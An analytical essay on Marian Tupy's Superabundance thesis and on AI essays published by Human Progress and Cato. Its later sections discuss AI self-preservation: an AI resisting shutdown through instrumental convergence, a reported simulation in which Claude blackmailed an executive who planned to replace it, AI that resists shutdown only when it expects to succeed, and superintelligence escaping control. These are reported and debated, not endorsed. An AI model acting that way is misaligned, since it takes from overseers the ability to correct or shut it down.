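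The more serious omission is environmental damage. When Tupy and Pooley presented their argument in Cato's online magazine, Cato Unbound, the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis accepted there that Ehrlich had been wrong about shortages, but wrote, "The problem now is not scarcity, but damage." The price of coal covers the cost of digging it up but usually not the harm from burning it. Coal can therefore become more abundant by Tupy and Pooley's measure while the climate gets worse, and a lower price encourages people to burn more.

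*How Dematerialization Is Changing the World* (2021), a reply in Cato Unbound, argues that rich economies increasingly produce more with fewer resources. A smartphone replaces a camera, a radio, a map and much else. The world's farmland peaked in 2000 and had shrunk by nearly 2 percent by 2017. The paper predicts that people will solve environmental problems as they have solved earlier ones.

Kallis answered in Cato Unbound's *Degrowth, Not Efficiency, Is What Matters* (2021) that the atmosphere responds to total emissions, not emissions per dollar of GDP. He argued that American resource use seems to fall partly because factories moved abroad. If the materials in imported goods are counted, America's use still grows with its economy. He couldn't see how Simon's mechanism would work for the climate, where emitters pay no price for carbon. His claim about carbon prices was too sweeping, since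 the European Union already charged for some emissions, but most of the world's emissions had no price.

Tupy has since conceded part of this. When Coy asked him about climate change, he said "I think there is something to" a carbon tax, though he worried about its effect on poor countries. In his 2026 article he wrote that the index does not show that pollution is imaginary, and that people should treat it as a side effect of human flourishing. A carbon tax makes sense only if market prices leave out some of the harm from emissions, and time prices leave it out too because they are calculated from market prices.

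### Does population growth cause abundance?

*Superabundance* claims that resources became more abundant while population grew, "not in spite of population growth but (in large part) because of it."

The argument begins with ideas, which Tupy thinks only human minds have produced so far. Few people invent anything, but a world of eight billion should still have many more inventors than the world of one billion in 1800. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, which rewards anyone who finds more of it, uses it more efficiently or replaces it. Customers then decide which inventions are worth keeping. A good idea can spread to everyone without running out, so one person's discovery can make billions of people better off.

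Tupy sums up superabundance as population times freedom. In his view, people must be free to speak, to try things and to sell what they make. He told The Atlas Society that if population were enough, China would always have been the richest country, since it had the most people for about 2,000 years.

The mechanism is plausible, but the statistics in the book and the index don't test it. The 2026 report says that each 1 percent increase in population corresponded to about 6.3 percent more abundance. Tupy and Pooley get this number by dividing total growth in abundance by total growth in population. The result would be 1 even if time prices had not changed, because both totals include population growth. The result also depends heavily on the period. For the five metals, the same calculation gives 8.4 for 1980 to 1990 and 4.2 for 1980 to 2018.

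Population, schooling, trade and energy use all grew over these years, and any of them could have contributed to the rise in abundance. Abundance also increases population, since cheaper food helps more children survive.

China shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Whaples reports that time prices fell by 97.5 percent there between 1980 and 2018, more than in any of the other 41 countries and territories. For most of that period, the government limited many couples to one child. The fall in time prices fits Tupy's claims about freedom, since China was opening its economy, but it doesn't suggest that a country needs rapid population growth to become richer. Tupy argues that China would have grown even more with the 400 million people whose births the government says it prevented. He could also point out that China benefited from ideas developed elsewhere, so the population that matters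 is the world's. That is reasonable, but we can't test it by comparing our world with one that had fewer people.

A falling population would be a better test, and Tupy expects the world's population to start shrinking around 2060. He told Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, that fewer brains would then mean fewer new ideas, unless greater freedom or advances in AI made up for the loss.

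## What Tupy and his publication say about AI

Tupy has written little about artificial intelligence, and most of it concerns whether AI could make up for a shrinking population. On November 10, 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he spoke about *Superabundance* at the COSM technology conference. Biles (2022), in *Marian L. Tupy Talks Economics, Falling Birth Rates, And Human Creativity*, quotes him as saying that only the human brain can have new ideas "unless AI comes to our rescue" or some form of supercomputing does. He also offered freedom as a remedy, since much of humanity still can't fully take part in exchanging ideas.

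### A substitute for missing people

Tupy said a little more about AI in *Humankind and the Infinite Resource Base*, which the Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank, published in March 2026. It is based on a talk he gave in Melbourne and goes through possible responses to a falling world population. Tupy said that subsidies for parents had failed in Hungary, Russia and South Korea. Cheaper housing might help, he said, but people now have so many interesting things to do that they give up more and more by spending time on children. He suggested that robotics might reduce what they give up, if an artificial womb could grow a fertilized egg and a robot nanny could raise the child.

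He then said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, could replace humans as a source of ideas, but he doubted that current systems were close. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were excellent at summarizing research but "not very good at coming up with their own ideas." He partly blamed their developers. When AIs showed some personality, for example by hallucinating, developers "beat it out of them." A new idea is by definition a surprise, so an AI that never surprises anyone can't supply one, but developers kept making AI less surprising, in part because many people believe it will kill us.

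A drop in hallucination is a poor example of lost creativity. An invented court case is surprising but useless, and training a model not to make up facts doesn't obviously stop it from producing new ideas.

Tupy's claim that language models are poor at new ideas no longer holds in mathematics, where AI has since solved long-standing open problems. His second point, that an AI would have to know that something is a problem and not just know the formula for solving it, holds up better, because mathematicians had already posed the problems that AI solved. But Tupy's own account of markets makes this less of an obstacle than he suggests. He describes the market as a giant supercomputer that shows people what to produce more of. If copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and an AI could respond to the price by looking for a substitute, without having noticed the shortage itself.

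Pooley seems to have said even less about AI. Mind Matters, a site about natural and artificial intelligence, features his COSM lecture but presents it as a talk on learning curves and time prices.

### Ideas without more people

In the Melbourne paper, Tupy imagines robotics, AI and solar power together allowing an army of robots to mine the asteroid belt for water, and he argues that humanity needs more knowledge, not more atoms. AI that makes discoveries supports his hopes for abundance but weakens his argument that ideas require more people.

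Tupy is not alone in linking population to economic growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) starts from a prediction of economic theory that economic growth will stagnate, and may even end, as population growth slows and turns negative. It then discusses the claim that AI changes this.

As a made-up example, suppose people do all the world's research. Halving their number would halve the research. Now suppose machines do nine times as much research as people, and the two are interchangeable. Halving the number of people would then cut total research by only 5 percent, from 10 units to 9.5. The fall in population would still matter for other reasons, but it would no longer be much of a threat to innovation.

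The example depends on the machines being good substitutes for people. If every discovery still needed a person to choose the question or run the trial, a smaller population would again slow discovery. Tupy allowed for AI from the start with his "unless," so he hasn't contradicted himself. But if machines are good substitutes, his formula for superabundance, population times freedom, would have to change to something like minds times freedom, and the case for having more children would lose one of its main economic arguments.

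### Jobs and wages

Human Progress publishes little about AI, and most of it is by writers other than Tupy. Human Progress' *Sitemap* (2026) lists 21 essays and interviews up to late March, in addition to the weekly roundups. Judging by their titles, one is mainly about AI and another is about robot housekeepers. The newsletter ran two AI essays in the first ten days of June.

The roundups also report useful applications. Cochran's roundup of June 14, 2026, described a Tampa hospital that uses software to detect sepsis early. Sepsis deaths there had fallen 68 percent since August 2022, saving an estimated 886 lives. That is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital could explain part of the drop.

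Chelsea Follett, the managing editor of Human Progress, interviewed Jay Richards of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, about AI and jobs for *Human Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The site dates the interview to May 3, 2024, but Richards says "here we are in 2022," so the conversation may be older.

Richards begins with the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Almost all Americans once lived and worked on farms, and fewer than 2 percent do now, yet most people who want a job have one. Machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and that spending creates new work. Richards worries more about speed. The move off the farms took generations, while a modern industry can vanish in a few years, and the promise of more jobs in two years doesn't help someone who can't pay the mortgage. He recommends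 a broad education and thinks interpersonal skills will become more valuable while some programming work disappears.

The fallacy is real, but avoiding it doesn't guarantee jobs for people. The amount of work can keep growing while machines do both the old work and the new. Richards sees that his argument also needs the premise that machines and humans are not relevantly alike. He says AI systems are sorting algorithms that run statistics, with no will or self-consciousness. That may be true, but an employer who wants a contract drafted doesn't need the drafter to be conscious.

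He also rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, because it would pay people not to work. He recalls that in the 1960s a group of scientists warned President Johnson that machines would take all the jobs and that a huge government program would have to support people. The scientists were wrong, but if machines did take all the jobs this time, his objection to the payments would be much weaker.

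Wages matter for Tupy's statistics too, because a time price is the price of a good divided by hourly pay. If AI cut prices by half but pay by three quarters, time prices would double, and *Superabundance*'s method would show people getting poorer even though goods were cheaper. That would be correct for many workers but misleading for people who lived on dividends or government payments, and someone with no job has no hourly wage to divide by. The measure has worked well for a century in which pay rose with productivity, but it may not work if AI raises productivity without raising pay.

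### The argument that AI could kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case against optimism about AI in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field.

Doomslayer published an essay opposing the book. In *The AI Debate*, Zimet (2026) reports the argument that an AI will not care about people unless its developers build that in, which nobody knows how to do. A superintelligence without such care could kill us without hating us, simply because it had another use for the atoms in our bodies. Yudkowsky compares it to an alien civilization that thinks at millions of times human speed. If he is right, developers can't learn by trial and error, because the first serious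 error would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide halt. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Soares argued that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop superintelligence. Yudkowsky went further in *Time* in 2023, writing that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data center and to run some risk of nuclear war. Zimet concedes that anyone who accepts the book's central claim will find it hard to argue against a ban.

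That claim is very strong because it requires that current methods would give a superintelligence aims that conflict with human survival, that it would act on them, and that nobody could stop it. Small doubts about each of these add up to considerable doubt about the conclusion. But even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be an emergency, so critics need to show that the risk is small, not just that extinction isn't certain.

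### Why would an AI resist being switched off?

In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress in March 2026, the philosopher Maarten Boudry questions whether a superintelligence would turn on people at all. He argues against "instrumental convergence," the thesis that almost any final goal gives an AI reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing changes to its goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

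Boudry thinks the argument treats AI too much like an animal. Natural selection gave animals goals that persist in nearly every situation, because those that didn't try to stay alive left fewer descendants. A chess program also has a goal in a loose sense, but only for the current game, and no program resists when someone unplugs it one move before checkmate. He argues that developers should give AI systems goals that apply only while the system is running and are always subject to new instructions. They could also set the reward to zero if a system resists shutdown.

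The essay addresses instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Simon Friederich left aside in their academic paper *The Selfish Machine*. There they responded to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who fears that competition between companies already exposes AI to natural selection. They argued that the process looks more like the breeding of domestic animals, since people choose which systems to copy and prefer obedient ones.

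The chess program is weak evidence because it has no representation of the plug, so it couldn't plan to protect the plug even if doing so would help it win. The worry is about systems that understand their own situation well enough to make such plans. In proposing goals for AI, Boudry also assumes that developers can reliably give an AI the goals they intend, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Trainers can penalize an AI for resisting shutdown only when they catch it, so the penalty might produce an AI that accepts shutdown or one that resists only when it expects to succeed.

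Boudry also discusses a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude, playing an email agent at a fictional company, blackmailed an executive who planned to replace it. He calls this role-play and says the scenario pointed so heavily toward blackmail that a model trained on human stories would naturally continue the plot. That is a good reason not to infer that Claude has a stable desire to survive, but it offers less reassurance about what such a model might do with real email. Boudry accepts this, and thinks current agents are too erratic for anyone to give them unrestricted access to an inbox or a bank account.

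Boudry's larger concession is that AI systems that copied themselves outside human control would face natural selection, and that the survivors could well resist being switched off. He therefore thinks self-replicating AI should probably be banned, although the site that published him usually favors leaving inventors alone.

### Bostrom's urn

Zimet accepts that AI could cause mass death, but says the same is true of intelligence in general. He compares Yudkowsky to the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, whose stories are mostly about scientists who uncover things they should have left alone. The comparison is entertaining, but the two men's shared mood is not evidence about whether AI in particular is dangerous.

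His main argument concerns an analogy from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis." Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but the more balls it draws, the more likely it is to draw a black one.

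Zimet answers by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who said in an interview that every white ball "reduces the number of black balls in the jar." Knowledge protects people as well as endangering them. Deutsch points out that an Oxfordshire winter night could kill a person who had no clothes or other technology. Zimet adds the example of the asteroid that wiped out about 76 percent of species 66 million years ago. Those species needed a way to deflect asteroids, which humans have recently developed.

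Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake between Bostrom and Deutsch. If every new technology carried the same 1 percent chance of destroying civilization, the chance of surviving 100 of them would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

and the chance of surviving 500 would be less than 1 percent. But suppose that each invention also makes the world safer, so the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.5, then 0.25, and keeps halving. The risks then add up to only about 2 percent, however many inventions follow. Deutsch's reply succeeds if the danger falls quickly enough. Zimet gives examples of knowledge that reduces danger, but they don't show how quickly the total falls, or that it falls at all.

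The order of the draws also matters, because a defense is useful only if it arrives before the threat. Zimet expects that an AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity could probably also prevent countless other disasters. That may be true of an AI that people can control, or one whose goals include helping them. So the first white ball to look for is a reliable way to make a superintelligence safe, and Deutsch's argument does not imply that building the superintelligence first is the best way to find it.

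Zimet also says that stagnating intelligence is an even surer route to extinction. This is plausible over millions of years, but a pause could be much shorter. If an asteroid of that size hits once every 66 million years, the chance of an impact in any fifty years is about one in 1.3 million. Pandemics would have been a better example, since they could kill a great many people within decades and AI might help prevent them. During a long pause, people would also die whom AI-assisted medicine could have saved.

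The essay ends by arguing that anyone optimistic about human intelligence should also be optimistic about artificial intelligence. It quotes Deutsch's remark that it is "racist" to think AIs more dangerous than humans, which Zimet takes as partly a joke. But people keep one another in check partly because no individual is more capable than everyone else combined, whereas a superintelligence might be.

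Zimet's conclusion also conflicts with Boudry's essay. Boudry thinks AI can be safe because it is unlike us. He writes that intelligence is "orthogonal" to goals, meaning that a very intelligent mind could want almost anything or nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning relies on much the same idea. If that idea is correct, an AI might understand morality perfectly and not care about it, so Zimet can't infer good behavior from intelligence. Richards denies that these machines are agents.

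These three can't be combined into a single position and attributed to Tupy. He edits the site, and its AI essays are mostly reassuring, but an editor can publish an argument without endorsing it.

### Does the record on resources carry over to AI?

A reader of *Superabundance* might still expect fears about AI to prove wrong, as Ehrlich's fears about metals did. Zimet encourages this expectation by listing earlier predictions of catastrophe, including resource collapse by the end of the twentieth century, though he admits that none of these catastrophes was impossible.

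Ehrlich's forecasts failed largely because rising prices reward people for relieving a shortage. When an AI is getting harder to control, no such price rise rewards people for fixing the problem. The AI may even become more profitable as it becomes more capable, while most of the danger falls on people who have no share in the profits. In this respect the risk is more like pollution than a copper shortage, and Tupy has accepted that market prices can leave out the harm from pollution.

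Commodity prices can't measure the risk of extinction either. If AI made mining cheaper, the Simon Abundance Index would keep rising until the day of a catastrophe. Tupy's own example of a forecast made in 1913 illustrates the same problem. Humanity's record of surviving predicted disasters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares can learn from the failed resource forecasts that pessimists tend to underestimate how well people adapt. AI developers study the failures of today's models and try to fix them, and they may get better at it. But the disagreement is over whether methods that work on weaker systems will still work on one that is smarter than the people testing it, and two centuries of commodity prices can't settle that.

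### Rules for AI

Tupy's colleagues at Cato oppose heavy restrictions. In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, Huddleston (2026) argues that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, Schlott (2026) looks to history for evidence that technology improves lives.

Doomslayer also published *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?* (2026), in which Adam Omary and Jennifer Huddleston criticize the GUARD Act. The bill would make all Americans verify their age before using a chatbot and would bar minors from "companion" chatbots. Parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to AI products attended the committee session on the bill. Omary and Huddleston reply that American suicide rates began rising around 2000 and declined modestly after 2018, even as generative AI spread. They also cite a survey in which 13 percent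 of young people had turned to a chatbot for help with their mental health, and over nine in ten of them said it had helped. In a study of about 1,000 users of the chatbot Replika, 30 said without being asked that it had saved them from suicide.

This is a fair challenge to a bill that would affect every adult who uses a chatbot, but the evidence is thin. The decline in suicides began about four years before ChatGPT came out, and a national rate could easily hide harm to a small group. The reports from users have no comparison group. Omary and Huddleston themselves say nobody knows how many lives chatbots have saved.

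Tupy's own position on AI rules is harder to establish. He believes that Europe grew rich partly because inventors stopped needing a ruler's permission, which suggests he would dislike a licensing system for AI developers. But he thinks a carbon tax may have merit, so he doesn't oppose every measure against a harm that markets ignore. On a podcast in November 2023, he discussed whether to pause AI, but his 2026 paper takes no position on a pause or any other AI rule. It mentions the fear that AI will kill us only to help explain why developers make their models so unsurprising.
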